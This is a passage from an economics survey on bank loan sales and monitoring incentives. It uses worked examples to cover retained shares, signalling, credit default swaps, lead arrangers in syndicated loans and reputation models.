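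If the guaranteed price is below $1,792, the bank would lose too little from neglect to spend the $18 on monitoring. Too high a guaranteed price doesn't work either, because banks run largely on borrowed money. Suppose the bank has $150 of its own to lose and guarantees the full $2,200. Buyers pay $60 more for the better guarantee, which gives the bank $210. In a bad year it loses $240 on the guarantee even if it has monitored, so it fails whether or not it monitors, and its depositors bear the rest of the loss. Chiesa shows that once a bank had the depositors' money, it would still choose the excessive guarantee, because it keeps the higher sale price in good years. She proposes a capital requirement that rises with the size of the guarantee.

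Earlier models, including Pennacchi's, had found that passing risk to others weakens monitoring. Chiesa attributes this to their assumption that the highest payoffs are the sign of a bank that monitors. Under that assumption, protection against losses can only weaken the incentive to monitor. Her own result requires a contract that separates losses caused by the economy from losses caused by the bank, and she makes this possible by assuming a pool so large that chance failures average out. In a pool of twenty loans, eight failures might just be bad luck. The guarantee is also a form of recourse, so US regulators in the 1980s would have treated such a sale as borrowing.

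### Paying the bank later

The timing of loan defaults gives information about how well the bank screened borrowers. Hartman-Glaser, Piskorski and Tchistyi (2009), in *Optimal Securitization with Moral Hazard*, asked what contract makes the best use of that information. In their model, a lender can screen borrowers at a cost before it makes a set of mortgages, but buyers can't see whether it did. Everyone can see when a mortgage defaults, so the contract can make payment depend on the timing. The lender values early payment more than the buyers do.

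The best contract turns out to be very simple. The buyers take the whole pool at once and pay the lender a single sum after a waiting period, provided that no loan has defaulted by then. One default, and the lender gets nothing. The waiting period is

t = ln[(w + s)/w] / [N(λ₁ − λ₀)],

where s is the cost of screening, w is what the lender expects to earn after paying it, N is the number of loans, and λ₀ and λ₁ are the yearly default rates with and without screening. If the lender needs money at the start to fund the loans, the buyers can pay that part immediately and make only the rest conditional.

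Suppose a bank has made twenty long-term loans of $100. They default at 5 percent a year if the bank screened them and 10 percent if it didn't, and screening all twenty cost $18. The buyers repay the $2,000 immediately and promise a later payment worth $140 to the bank today, or $122 after the cost of screening. The formula gives a wait of ln(140/122)/(20 × 0.05) = 0.138 years, or about 50 days. If the bank discounts the future at 5 percent a year, the payment is about $162. A bank that screened has an 87 percent chance of getting it, and a bank that didn't has a 76 percent chance. The higher chance is worth $18 today, just enough to cover the screening.

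If the bank sold each loan under a separate contract of this kind, the wait would be 2.75 years. Pooling shortens it because the bank either screened all the loans or screened none, so a default on any of them is evidence about the rest.

Hartman-Glaser and colleagues compared this contract with the two usual stakes, an equal slice and a first-loss piece. The equal slice was very inefficient, and for some parameter values no slice could both motivate the lender and leave the buyers a profit. The first-loss piece did much better, though it fell further behind the best contract when the lender was more impatient or the two default rates were closer together. In one example with an impatient lender and similar default rates, the best contract was worth over 0.12 percent more to the lender than the first-loss piece. They think the first-loss piece did well mainly because it pays out early, and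 they recommend that any rule requiring lenders to hold one keep the holding period short.

This advice suits screening better than monitoring. Once the 50 days are over, the bank in the example has been paid and has no reason to look at a borrower's accounts again. The model also assumes that, given the bank's effort, defaults are independent. If a recession can make several sound loans default together, a contract that cancels the whole payment after one default punishes the bank for bad luck, much as a thin first-loss piece does.

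### Pay that depends on the defaults so far

To keep a bank monitoring its loans, a contract must leave the bank with something at stake for as long as the loans last. Pagès and Possamaï (2012), in *A mathematical treatment of bank monitoring incentives*, worked out such a contract for a bank that decides at every moment which loans in a pool to monitor. In their model, each default may make the remaining loans riskier, and both the bank and the investors see every default as it happens.

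To keep the bank monitoring, each default must reduce the present value of the bank's expected future pay by at least the saving from neglect divided by the resulting increase in default risk. If monitoring costs $0.90 a year per loan and neglect raises a loan's yearly default rate from 5 to 10 percent, each default must reduce that value by at least $0.90/0.05 = $18. This is the earlier incentive constraint, with the loss of future pay in place of the retained share.

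While no loan defaults, the bank's expected pay rises, but the investors pay it nothing until that expected pay reaches a threshold. The next default pushes it back below the threshold, and payments stop. At first, deferring pay costs the investors less than paying immediately, because a bank with more to lose is easier to motivate.

A default can leave the bank with too little to lose. Suppose its expected pay is $27 when a loan defaults. A reduction of $18 would leave $9, but the bank needs at least $18 at stake to keep monitoring the remaining loans. The contract solves this with a lottery. With a 50 percent chance the pool continues and the bank's expected pay is $18, and otherwise the investors liquidate the pool and the bank gets nothing. On average the bank is left with $9, as the incentive requires, and the threat of liquidation gives it a reason to monitor that an exhausted first-loss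 piece can't.

The threat of liquidation is expensive, since the loans are still worth holding when the investors carry it out. Both sides would then gain by agreeing to carry on, so the model works only because it assumes that they can commit not to. *Bank monitoring incentives under moral hazard and adverse selection* (Hernández Santibáñez, Possamaï and Zhou, 2019) extends the model to investors who don't know whether a bank is efficient. The contracts for both kinds of bank keep the same main features, postponing pay until performance is good and raising the risk of liquidation when it is poor.

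### Selling the retained share gradually

In practice, lenders rarely sign contracts like these. They more often keep a share of the loan and sell it off over time. Gryglewicz and colleagues show that this can be the best arrangement when a lender must both screen and monitor. Their main model has a single loan that pays interest until it defaults and is then worth nothing. Default is therefore public, and when it happens the lender loses whatever stake it still holds.

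How carefully a lender monitors at any moment depends on how much it would lose if the loan defaulted then. How carefully it screens depends on the size of its stake and how long it expects to hold it, because a badly chosen borrower stays risky for the life of the loan. If only monitoring were hidden, the lender should keep a constant share until default, whereas if only screening were hidden, it should hold the whole loan until a certain date and then sell all of it. When both are hidden, the best contract has the lender start with a larger share than monitoring alone requires, to reward careful screening, and then gradually reduce it. The lender sells fastest at the beginning and slows down as its share approaches what monitoring requires.

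If holding the loan is expensive or monitoring achieves little for its cost, the lender's share falls to zero. In one numerical example, the lender starts with about 20 percent and has sold everything after about a year, which is roughly how long lead banks hold the loans they arrange for institutional investors. A lender that sells everything can still have done useful work. In another example that ends in a complete sale after a year, screening and monitoring together lengthen the expected time to default by about 15 percent, although monitoring accounts for only about 4 percent. Both examples depend on the lender being very short of cash. In the second, the lender discounts the future at 25 percent a year, while investors discount it at 5 percent.

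A lender with two loans does better by keeping a junior piece, which a single default wipes out, than by keeping a share of each loan. It sells this piece gradually too. The case for keeping the first-loss piece therefore still holds when the lender can sell over time, at least if the two loans default independently.

In one variation, separate firms screen and monitor the loan, as often happens with mortgages. Each firm needs a stake, but the stakes can't add up to more than the whole loan, so a larger stake for the monitor means a smaller one for the screener. Both tasks are done less well than when a single lender does them together. In another variation, a credit rating lets investors see how carefully the lender screened. Screening improves, but the lender then keeps a smaller share of the loan and monitors less.

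All these contracts that run over time rely on defaults coming to light promptly and on the lender being unable to choose when they happen. This is a strong assumption for loan sales, because the selling bank usually continues to collect the payments and deal with the borrower. A bank that would lose its bonus if a loan defaulted in the next month could lend the borrower enough to make one more payment, or agree to a later due date. None of the three models allows for this. The temptation would be greatest under the contract of Hartman-Glaser and colleagues, in which the bank loses everything if a default occurs on day 49 but nothing if it occurs on day 51.

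## What a retained share tells buyers, and when they can believe it

Keeping part of a loan gives the bank a reason to monitor the borrower. It may also help the bank sell the rest, apart from any effect on monitoring. A bank that knows its loan is good gives up less by keeping some of it than a bank that is passing off a bad loan as a good one, so buyers may take the retained share as evidence of quality. Economists call this signalling. Under either explanation, buyers should pay more per dollar of loan when the bank keeps a larger share, so a higher price doesn't show which explanation is right.

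### The share as a signal

Hayne Leland and David Pyle proposed the idea in 1977 for entrepreneurs who sell part of their own project, and Peter DeMarzo and Darrell Duffie developed it in 1999 for firms that sell securities. Bougheas and Worrall (2018), in *Portfolio Sales and Signaling*, apply it to bank loans. The argument has four premises:

- The bank knows whether its loan is good or bad, and buyers don't.
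- Nothing the bank does after the sale changes the loan's quality.
- The bank prefers cash now, so keeping any part of the loan costs it something.
- Buyers can see how much of the loan it keeps.

A bank with a bad loan would like to sell it at the price of a good one. To do that it must keep as much as a bank with a good loan would, and the part it keeps is worth less than buyers think. If the share is large enough, the bank does better to admit that the loan is bad and sell all of it. Writing V₁ for the value of a good loan and V₀ for the value of a bad one, the smallest share that works is

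α = (1 + β)(V₁ − V₀) / [(1 + β)V₁ − V₀].

Suppose the earlier values of $107 and $104 now differ because of the borrower, and monitoring can't change them. With β at 0.05, the formula gives a retained share of 37.7 percent. A bank with a bad loan gets $109.20 by selling all of it. It would also get $109.20 by keeping 37.7 percent and selling the rest as a good loan, so it has nothing to gain by pretending. A bank with a good loan gets $110.33 by keeping 37.7 percent, which is more than the $109.20 it would get by selling the whole loan to buyers who thought it was bad.

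The signal costs the bank with the good loan $2.02, since it would get $112.35 if buyers knew the loan was good. This cost brings the economy no benefit, because the borrower repays the same amount whoever owns the loan. Bougheas and Worrall show that a bank with a strong enough need for cash would do better, on average, if it committed to selling every loan whole before learning which ones were good. If half the loans in the example were good, this would save about $1 a loan.

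The theory predicts that a bank with several grades of loans will keep more of the better ones and none of the worst. Bougheas and Worrall cite studies that support this prediction and one that found the reverse, with banks nearly always keeping their riskiest assets. Their explanation is that a bank selling whole portfolios may keep the same fraction of its best and worst portfolios, and so keep some bad loans.

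### The share as a reason to monitor

The best-known incentive model, published by Bengt Holmström and Jean Tirole in 1997, begins with why a borrower needs monitoring, before it gets to the incentive constraint. The borrower can choose a worse project that it privately prefers. The bank can prevent this at a cost, but buyers can't see whether it has.

Suppose a bakery's project pays $120 if it succeeds, of which the bakery owes $110. The project succeeds 95 percent of the time with careful management and 90 percent with careless management, but carelessness saves the owner effort worth $2. Carelessness costs the owner only 0.05 × $10 = $0.50 in expected profit, so an unmonitored owner will be careless. If $50 is recovered when the project fails, carelessness costs the owner and lenders together 0.05 × $70 = $3.50. Monitoring is worthwhile because this loss exceeds the $2.90 total of the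 owner's saved effort and the bank's $0.90 monitoring cost. Monitoring raises the expected loan repayment by 0.05 × $60 = $3, so the bank must keep at least 30 percent of the loan for its share of the gain to cover its cost. Buyers who see that the bank has kept that much can expect a careful owner.

In the model, whether a firm needs a monitor depends on how much of its own money it has. If the bakery had borrowed less and stood to keep $50 of the $120, carelessness would cost its owner $2.50, and the owner would be careful without supervision. Firms with plenty of their own money can therefore borrow directly from investors, firms with less need a bank that holds a stake, and firms with very little can't borrow at all. The bank has to fund its stakes from its own capital. At $32.10 a loan, a bank with $321 can monitor only ten such loans, so when banks lose capital, some firms that depend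 on monitoring can no longer borrow.

### Observations that would tell them apart

Both accounts can be true of the same loan, but they lead to different conclusions when the share, the bank's costs or the bank's later behaviour changes.

| Change or observation | If the share is a signal | If the share is an incentive |
|---|---|---|
| β rises from 0.05 to 0.07 | Share falls from 37.7% to 30.6% | Share stays at 30% |
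| Monitoring becomes cheaper | Share doesn't change | Share falls |
| The law makes every bank keep the same share | Loans repay as before, and buyers learn less | Loans repay better, if the share is large enough |
| The bank later sells its share | Loan repays as before | Loan repays worse |
| Bank's effort after the sale | Unrelated to the share | Greater when the share is larger |

The first row follows from the signalling formula. Waiting for money hurts a bank more when it needs cash, so a smaller retained share is enough to deter imitators. Buyers therefore have to know how badly the bank needs cash before they can interpret its share. The last row is the most useful in practice, because it doesn't require anyone to know what the bank knew on the day of the sale.

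Many common findings fit both explanations. For example, banks that keep more of their loans to little-known firms may do so because those firms need more monitoring, or because buyers can't tell the good firms from the bad. That difficulty widens the gap between V₁ and V₀, which raises the share a bank must keep as a signal.

### When the share is believable

Certification means giving buyers a reason to believe that a loan is sound or that the bank will monitor it. A retained share can certify a loan if buyers can see the share, the bank hasn't insured it and can't quietly resell it, and it is large enough to cover the cost of monitoring.

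Buyers who see the bank's share on the day of the sale can't be sure the bank will keep it. In the earlier example, the bank kept 30 percent of a $100 loan. That share is worth $32.10, or $31.20 after the $0.90 cost of monitoring. Once the bank has the buyers' money, it could sell the share anonymously to someone who assumes that monitoring will continue. It would receive $32.10 in cash, worth $33.71 to the bank at a β of 0.05, and avoid the monitoring cost, for a total gain of about $2.50.

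The bank is still tempted to resell its share even if the second buyer knows that monitoring will stop. That buyer would pay 30 percent of $104, or $31.20, which is worth $32.76 to the bank. The bank gains $1.56, and the first buyers lose $2.10 because nobody is monitoring their part of the loan. Disclosing the resale afterwards therefore doesn't protect them. They need a contract that forbids the resale, or some later penalty for it. The retained share also fails as a signal of loan quality if the bank can resell it at once, since keeping a share for a week costs a bank with a bad loan almost nothing.

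A bank can also remove its incentive to monitor without selling its share, by insuring it. In a credit default swap, one party pays a regular premium and the other covers the loss if a named borrower defaults. The bank in the example receives $33 on its share if the borrower succeeds and $15 if it fails. A swap that pays $18 on default leaves the bank with $33 either way, less the premium, so it gains nothing by monitoring. The buyers still see a 30 percent share in the bank's name. If the seller of the swap also believes the bank will monitor, it charges $0.90 for protection that will cost it $1.80 on average.

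International capital rules give banks a reason to insure the share of a loan they keep, because a bank can hold less capital against a loan once it has bought protection on it (Shan, Tang and colleagues, 2021, *Credit Default Swaps and Bank Regulatory Capital*). A bank that is short of capital therefore has a strong motive both to sell loans and to insure the part it keeps.

The last condition is the size of the retained share in dollars, rather than as a percentage. If monitoring lowers a borrower's chance of default by one percentage point and a default destroys half the loan's value, a bank that keeps 5 percent of the loan gains $250 by monitoring a $1 million loan and $74,000 by monitoring a $296 million one. The larger sum pays for a good deal of an analyst's time. Since the work of reading a firm's accounts doesn't grow in proportion to its debts, a percentage too small to justify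 monitoring a small loan may be enough for a large one.

### Who can enforce the loan after a sale or a swap

A lender monitors by using its rights under the loan contract to demand information, object to new borrowing or threaten to call the loan. These control rights can end up with a party that doesn't bear the losses. Parlour and Winton (2010) compare loan sales and swaps on this basis in *Laying off Credit Risk*.

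In their model, a bank makes a loan and then learns privately whether the borrower needs monitoring to behave well. The bank also becomes short of capital and wants to shed the loan's risk. If it sells the loan outright, the buyer gets the control rights and can monitor, but doesn't know whether this borrower needs it. If the bank buys a swap instead, it keeps the control rights and the knowledge, but no longer has a reason to monitor. The seller of the swap has a reason to monitor, but has neither the control rights nor the knowledge.

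| Arrangement | Who bears the loss | Who has the control rights | Who has a reason to monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank keeps the loan | Bank | Bank | Bank |
| Outright sale | Buyer | Buyer | Buyer, without the bank's knowledge |
| Participation in the whole loan | Buyer | Bank | Nobody who can |
| Swap on the whole loan | Seller of the swap | Bank | Nobody who can |

The participation of the 1980s belongs with the swap in this table. Parlour and Winton note that when a loan contract forbids the bank to transfer the loan, American law still lets the bank sell a participation in it, but the right to collect from the borrower stays with the bank. They cite a study of syndicated loans in which 63 percent of contracts required the borrower's approval for a sale. Such a clause pushes a bank that needs to shed risk towards a participation or a swap, even though it appears to prevent quiet resale.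 Nobody then monitors the loan, whereas the buyer in an outright sale might have.

Whether a buyer monitors depends on what it can infer from the sale. With the earlier figures, monitoring costs $0.90 and saves $3.00 if the borrower needs it. A buyer that can't tell borrowers apart monitors if more than 30 percent of them need monitoring. When one in five does, the expected saving is $0.60 per loan, so the buyer monitors none of them. When half do, the buyer monitors every loan and wastes $0.90 on each borrower who didn't need it.

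In the model, the bank's cost of capital determines how much buyers can infer. If capital is cheap, the bank sells only the loans that need monitoring and keeps the rest. Buyers understand this and, if they have enough at stake, monitor exactly the borrowers who need it, but the bank has to keep funding the good loans. If capital is expensive, the bank sells all its loans, and buyers monitor either too much or not at all. Some firms would then borrow more than their project requires so that buyers have enough at stake to make monitoring worthwhile.

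In the basic model, swaps never beat sales, because if only banks bought protection, sellers would know that every buyer was a bank and price the swaps accordingly. Real swap markets also include investors who buy protection for other reasons, and a bank can trade through intermediaries so that sellers can't tell it from those investors. Suppose the buyers of a loan are monitoring it. A swap priced at the resulting low default rate would cost the bank less than a sale, because loan buyers deduct the cost of monitoring from the price they pay and the swap seller has no such cost. The bank would therefore buy the swap instead, monitoring would stop, and the swap would turn out to be priced too low. Parlour and Winton conclude that if the swap market is always active, either its dealers charge enough to keep banks out, and so make excess profits, or loan buyers don't monitor.

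But a bank that deals with the market repeatedly and has a reputation to lose might buy the swap and monitor anyway. That would be the best arrangement, because the party with the knowledge would also have the control rights.

The evidence on swaps is also mixed. In a study that Parlour and Winton cite, the start of swap trading on a firm's debt slightly lowered borrowing costs for safe and transparent firms and raised them for the firms most likely to need monitoring. *Do Banks Still Monitor When There is a Market for Credit Protection?* (Shan, Tang and Winton, 2019) found that banks asked for less collateral and set looser terms once swaps were available. The change was larger for safer firms and for lenders with easier access to swaps. Shan, Tang and Winton think swaps made loan contracts more effective for better borrowers, while a published discussion, *How do lenders monitor?* (2019),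 describes the same finding as consistent with a weaker incentive to monitor. Looser terms are compatible with either reading, because a bank would relax them if it had stopped caring about default or if the borrower had never needed strict ones.

Swaps were also rare at most banks in the early years. Between 1999 and 2003, only 23 of the American bank holding companies with assets over $1 billion used credit derivatives, but those 23 held more than 60 percent of the assets.

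### Lead banks and their shares

Syndicated loans offer the most evidence on retained shares. One bank, the lead arranger, negotiates with the borrower, recruits the other lenders and usually administers the loan, so the other lenders rely on it much as buyers rely on an originator.

Sufi (2007), in *Information Asymmetry and Financing Arrangements*, found that the lead kept a larger share of the loan, and recruited a smaller and more concentrated group of lenders, when the borrower required more investigation and monitoring. Sufi reads this as evidence of moral hazard, but it fits signalling about as well, for the reason given above. Where information asymmetry was potentially severe, the other lenders tended to be nearer the borrower and to have lent to it before, which suggests that they partly relied on their own knowledge.

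Other lenders might accept a lower interest rate when the lead keeps more of the loan. Simply comparing loans can't show whether they do, because the lead wants a higher rate for holding more of one borrower's risk, and the observed rate is a compromise between the two demands. Ivashina (2005), in *The Effects of Syndicate Structure on Loan Spreads*, used the lead's existing loans to find changes in the lead's demand that don't affect the other lenders' demand. If the existing loans are in industries that tend to default together with the new borrower's, the lead will want to hold less of the new loan, but the other lenders have no reason to care what else the lead owns.

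The sample began with 23,087 American loans from 1993 to 2004, though the lead's share was known for only 30 percent of them. In this draft, a 10 percent increase in the lead's share lowered the spread that other lenders required by about 50 basis points, a third of the average spread. The published version, *Asymmetric information effects on loan spreads* (Ivashina, 2009), put the effect of the information gap at about 4 percent of the total cost of credit, which is much more plausible. Both versions support the claim that other lenders value the lead's share, but neither can show why, because signalling and monitoring imply the same fall in the spread, as the draft acknowledges.

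The draft also assumed that leads keep their shares. Resale usually needed the consent of the borrower and a majority of the lenders, and the other lenders would notice it. Blickle, Fleckenstein and colleagues checked this assumption in *Do Lead Arrangers Retain Their Lead Shares?* (2020, revised January 2026), using a register in which American bank supervisors record who owns each large syndicated loan over its life. Their data cover 71,007 loans to 25,839 borrowers between 1993 and 2018.

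How often lead lenders sell their whole share depends on the type of loan. Blickle and colleagues count a lead as having sold out if it holds less than 0.5 percent of the loan. By that definition, leads sold out of only 3 percent of credit lines and 12 percent of term loans meant for banks. They sold out of 48 percent of term loans meant for institutional investors, such as loan funds, soon after origination, and 61 percent at some point in the loan's life. Leads sell these institutional loans quickly. Their average share was 47 percent in the commercial database that earlier researchers used, 13 percent within ten days and 6 percent within a year, while the number of lenders rose from 5 to about 180.

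Much of this selling is planned before the loan is made. Many loan funds are offshore for tax reasons and could lose their tax status if they lent directly, so they agree in advance to buy from the banks as soon as trading begins. The 47 percent share was meant to be temporary, and it can't have assured buyers of anything beyond the first few days. It is also increasingly hard for outsiders to find out how much the lead holds. The commercial database now gives the lead's share for fewer than 10 percent of term loans and fewer than 1 percent of institutional ones.

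A lead that sells a term loan may still have money at stake with the same borrower. About half of term loans come with a credit line, which the lead nearly always keeps, and a default on one loan usually counts as a default on the other. Even counting all its exposure to the borrower, the lead had practically none at some point for 17 percent of institutional term loans, worth about $200 billion. A credit line is also an odd stake for motivating the lead, because it is closer to the senior piece than to the first-loss piece. It often has its own collateral, and in default lenders typically recover 95 percent of a credit line, against 80 percent of a term loan. But an undrawn line needs much less capital, and firms tend to draw on their lines just when they are in trouble, which increases the lead's exposure.

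Blickle and colleagues found that loans the lead had sold did slightly better than those it had kept. They should have done worse if the lead's share were the main thing keeping it careful. After allowing for the interest rate, the industry and other features of the loan, sold loans were 1.5 percentage points less likely to miss payments later, compared with an average rate of 2.4 percent. The result held among loans from the same lead at the same date that the lead had rated as equally risky. A 2022 version of the paper, *The Myth of the Lead Arranger’s Share*, presented the sales as a challenge to the theory of retained shares. The 2026 revision is milder and acknowledges that credit lines may serve the same purpose as a retained share.

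Selling out could still do some harm. Before marketing a loan, the lead often promises the borrower a maximum interest rate. If bad news arrives in the six weeks or so before the loan closes, investors won't buy at that rate, and the lead has to keep what it can't sell. When the price of a borrower's other loans fell by 1 percent in this period, the lead was about one percentage point less likely to sell out. So the loans that leads keep include many that have already gone wrong, and these would do worse than the sold ones even if the leads monitored them more carefully. Blickle and colleagues give this as part of the explanation for their result. The comparison makes a large harm from weaker monitoring unlikely, but it could hide a smaller one.

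In *The Paradox of Liquid Loans*, Mora and Sowerbutts (2008) reached the opposite conclusion. Borrowers whose lead bank kept a larger share of the loan were less likely to default over the next three years and became more profitable, and shareholders seemed to expect this when the borrower announced the loan. The same pattern would appear if the retained share were a good signal of loan quality, because lead banks would keep more of the loans they knew to be good.

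Some of the variation in shares has nothing to do with the borrower. Irani, Iyer and colleagues (2021), in *The Rise of Shadow Banking*, used surprises in how the United States adopted new capital rules to compare different banks' holdings of the same loan, and found that banks with less capital kept less. A small share may therefore show only that the bank is short of capital. There is also some evidence, from Colombo, Grigolon and Tarantino (2025), that lead banks keep smaller shares when the lenders have owners in common. If the lead deceived another lender, those owners would lose at that lender what they gained at the lead, so the lead has less need to prove anything about the loan or its own future effort.

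### Measuring what the bank does

Default rates are an indirect guide to monitoring, because they also depend on which borrowers the bank chose. A few studies measure monitoring directly.

*Bank monitoring* found that lead banks that kept a larger share of a loan monitored more, which signalling alone would not predict. Lead banks also monitored more when the borrower's finances deteriorated. Banks that planned to monitor closely might choose to keep more, so the link doesn't prove that the share caused the effort. But the signalling and incentive explanations differ most clearly on this link, and the finding favours the incentive explanation.

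*The Impact of Skin in the Game on Bank Behavior* (Hibbeln and Osterkamp, 2020) compares similar European mortgages from the same bank at the same time, some in pools where the bank had kept a share and some in pools where it had not. The European Union's 5 percent rule, which took effect in 2011, limits what investors there may buy, so banks could still issue deals without a retained share by selling them only to investors elsewhere. The study includes only banks that issued both kinds of pool, and follows 2.4 million loans in 156 pools until the end of 2017, with nearly 25 million quarterly observations. The bank kept managing the loans in every pool.

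Banks worked harder on the loans in which they had a stake. They were about three times as likely to update a borrower's rating or revalue the house, and their ratings predicted default better. These loans were 58 percent less likely to stop performing, and those that did were about 40 percent more likely to recover. Their borrowers spent 12 fewer months in arrears. The banks' stakes reduced losses by about €112 per loan per year, or €1.75 million a year for an average pool.

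This is the strongest evidence here for the incentive account. A bank that updates a rating years after the sale can't be signalling what it knew on the day of the sale, and a share required by law reveals little about the loans anyway. The main worry is that banks may have put better loans into the pools in which they kept a share. Hibbeln and Osterkamp found no sign of this in the loans' recorded features, and they point out that supervisors, who can see the bank's own files, could easily detect it. Another difficulty is that few pools had a qualifying share in 2009 and 2010 and most did afterwards, so the comparison is partly between older and newer pools, although Hibbeln and Osterkamp also used other statistical methods to isolate the effect of the share.

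The effect is surprisingly large for a stake that was often about 5 percent. In the earlier pool of twenty loans, an equal slice of that size fell far short of covering the cost of monitoring, though a first-loss piece did cover it. The study records only whether the bank kept at least 5 percent, not which of these two forms the stake took. Checking a mortgage may also cost so little that even a small stake covers it.

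### Other reasons a loan gets monitored

Banks sometimes monitor loans carefully even with almost nothing at stake. UCLA Anderson Review describes research by Sheila Jiang, Shohini Kundu and a co-author which found that banks kept closely monitoring loans they had mostly sold. Blickle and colleagues cite the same work for one possible motive, that the bank can extract payments from the borrower when it renegotiates the terms. This would make monitoring profitable for the negotiating bank, whatever share of the loan it holds.

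Covenants may also help protect loan buyers. These are terms that the borrower must observe, such as a limit on its debts, and a breach lets lenders step in before a payment is missed. But someone has to check the borrower's accounts to find a breach. According to *Bank monitoring*, lenders use other monitoring alongside covenants when it helps them check compliance, and can otherwise use it in place of covenants. In loans to risky companies, the covenants that need regular testing are now mostly in the credit lines, and the institutional term loans have few. The bank with the credit line therefore has both a stake and the means to protect it, and the holders of the term loan benefit from its monitoring without paying for it. But they can't be sure that the bank will act in their interest, because a bank with good collateral may be content to see its own line repaid.

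Buyers could also monitor the borrower themselves. Institutional investors study a borrower before they commit, and some question its managers. But a typical institutional loan then has some 180 owners, each with about half a percent, and if each monitored the borrower they would duplicate one another's work, which Diamond's savers avoided by using a bank. These loans also have few covenants, which gives their owners few rights to use. Parlour and Winton treat such a loan as very expensive to monitor, so it hardly matters who holds the control rights. Where a private equity firm owns the borrower, it may watch the company more closely than any lender would, and research that Blickle and colleagues cite suggests that lenders then rely less on the lead's share.

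Supervisors can also make a bank monitor. In *The Impact of Bank Supervision on Corporate Credit*, Ivanov and Wang (2019) used the assignment of federal examiners to syndicated loans to show that lead banks monitored more, and rated borrowers lower, under closer scrutiny. The amount of monitoring can also vary when a bank keeps the whole loan. The construction lender that Heitz and colleagues studied had not syndicated its loans, yet its inspections became more intensive when the local economy weakened or the bank was in difficulty.

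These alternatives cover many sold loans, but probably not all. A lead that has sold its term loan and has no credit line with the borrower has no stake left and few covenants to enforce. If it chose the borrower carefully, the reason may be that it risked being stuck with a loan it couldn't sell. If it is still careful afterwards, it must have another reason, such as wanting to sell the next loan to the same investors.

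## Reputation as a substitute for a retained share

A bank that wants to keep selling loans has a reason to monitor those it has already sold, because buyers may pay less for its future loans if the earlier ones default. Before the 2008 crisis, bankers usually gave this answer when asked why they would monitor loans they no longer owned. Winton and Yerramilli work out when the threat of a lower price is enough to make a bank monitor.

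### What a default costs the bank

In the model, a bank makes one loan each period, sells it to new buyers and then decides whether to monitor it. Buyers can't see whether the bank monitors, only whether its previous loan defaulted. A default is a noisy sign of a failure to monitor, because monitored loans sometimes default and unmonitored ones usually don't. The bank's reputation is high if its last loan was repaid and low if that loan defaulted.

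Let G be the extra value to the bank of having a high reputation rather than a low one. Neglecting the current loan saves m and raises the chance of a default by Δ. The bank suffers the consequences one period later, and δ, the discount factor, is the value today of a dollar at that time. The bank therefore monitors if

δΔG ≥ m.

A high reputation is valuable only if it raises the price of the next loan. The bank in the model has no competitors, so it can charge borrowers for the whole benefit of monitoring. If the project pays X when it succeeds and C when it fails, buyers pay Δ(X − C) more for a loan they expect the bank to monitor. Because the bank gets this money immediately, the increase is worth

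A = Δ(1 + β)(X − C).

Reputation cannot induce the bank to monitor every loan. If it did, buyers would pay the same price after a default as after a repayment, G would be zero, and the bank would have no reason to monitor. A good record has value only if buyers expect less monitoring after a default. Rational buyers expect this only if it is true, so the bank must neglect some of the loans it makes after a default.

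Suppose the bank monitors with probability q₀ after a repaid loan and q₁ after a default. It can't strictly prefer to monitor, since it would then monitor every time. The saving from neglect must therefore exactly equal the damage to the bank's record. These two amounts cancel out, and the only remaining difference between a good record and a bad one is the price of the next loan:

G = (q₀ − q₁)A.

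G can't be larger than A, which it reaches if the bank always monitors after a repayment and never after a default. Reputation can therefore motivate monitoring only if

m ≤ δΔA.

When this holds, the best the bank can do is always monitor after a repaid loan and monitor with probability 1 − m/(δΔA) after a default.

If the borrower's outside option is zero, the bank can set the repayment R equal to X. A bank that retains a share α of the loan then monitors if m ≤ αΔ(X − C). Substituting for A in the reputation condition gives the same inequality with δ(1 + β)Δ in place of α, so reputation gives the bank the same incentive to monitor as a retained share of that size.

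In the earlier example, monitoring cost $0.90 and the bank had to keep 30 percent of the loan. With Δ = 0.05, β = 0.05 and δ = 0.95, reputation gives the bank the same incentive to monitor as keeping only 5 percent. A default would cost the bank at most $3.15 on its next loan, and not monitoring makes a default 5 percentage points more likely. The expected loss is worth at most $0.15 today, which is less than the $0.90 the bank saves by not monitoring, so reputation alone is not enough to make it monitor.

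More patience would hardly help, since even with δ at 1 the equivalent share is 5.25 percent. Reputation is weak here because monitoring has little effect on this loan, so buyers pay little extra for it and neglect seldom causes a default. A greater need for cash strengthens reputation, because the bank then cares more about the price it gets for its next loan. It also makes a retained share more expensive, so reputation is most useful to the banks that would find it hardest to keep a share.

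The 5 percent also depends on buyers forgiving a default as soon as the bank's next loan is repaid. If they never trusted the bank again after a default, the bank would gain $3.15 − $0.90 = $2.25 on each loan by monitoring while their trust lasted, and the trust would have a 95 percent chance of surviving each loan. That trust would be worth 2.25/(1 − 0.95 × 0.95) = $23.08 to the bank. Failing to monitor would raise the chance of losing it by 5 points, which would cost the bank about $1.10 today, so the bank would spend the $0.90 to monitor.

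This harsher punishment works, but even a bank that monitored every loan would, on average, permanently lose its buyers' trust after twenty loans through bad luck alone. Winton and Yerramilli set such punishments aside because defaults rarely shut a real lender out of the market permanently. Buyers could soften the punishment by using a lottery to decide whether to impose it, but many separate investors would then have to agree on the outcome.

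Competition would probably weaken reputation as an incentive to monitor. *Lender Moral Hazard and Reputation in Originate-to-Distribute Markets* (Winton and Yerramilli, 2015), an earlier draft, models a bank that sometimes faces a rival with its own reputation to protect. A bank with a good record can always outbid a rival with a bad one, but two banks with equally good records compete away much of the value of those records. Monitoring is harder to sustain when a rival is more likely to appear or to have a good record. The model does not let a bank protect its record by rescuing a failing loan, as sponsors of loan pools have sometimes done.

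### Combining a record with a retained share

Reputation works better when the loan is safer and the bank needs cash more. Suppose a $100 loan has X = $105 and C = $95, and monitoring raises the chance of success from 0.85 to 0.95 at a cost of $0.10. β is 0.12, δ is 0.95, and the borrower's outside option is again zero. The loan is worth $104.50 with monitoring and $103.50 without it. A is $1.12, so reputation can sustain monitoring that costs up to 0.95 × 0.10 × $1.12 = $0.106, slightly more than the actual cost of $0.10.

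A bank without a record would have to keep 10 percent of this loan to have a reason to monitor it. The table compares this case with what a bank can do once it has a record. The last column shows what one loan is worth to the bank, valuing cash at 1 + β and subtracting the cost of monitoring.

| Arrangement | Share kept | Monitoring | Value to the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither share nor record | 0% | Never | $115.92 |
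| Share alone | 10% | Always | $115.69 |
| Record alone | 0% | Always after a repaid loan, 6% of the time after a default | $116.94 after a repaid loan, $115.98 after a default |
| Record and share | 0% after a repaid loan, 8.4% after a default | Always | $116.94 after a repaid loan, $115.89 after a default |

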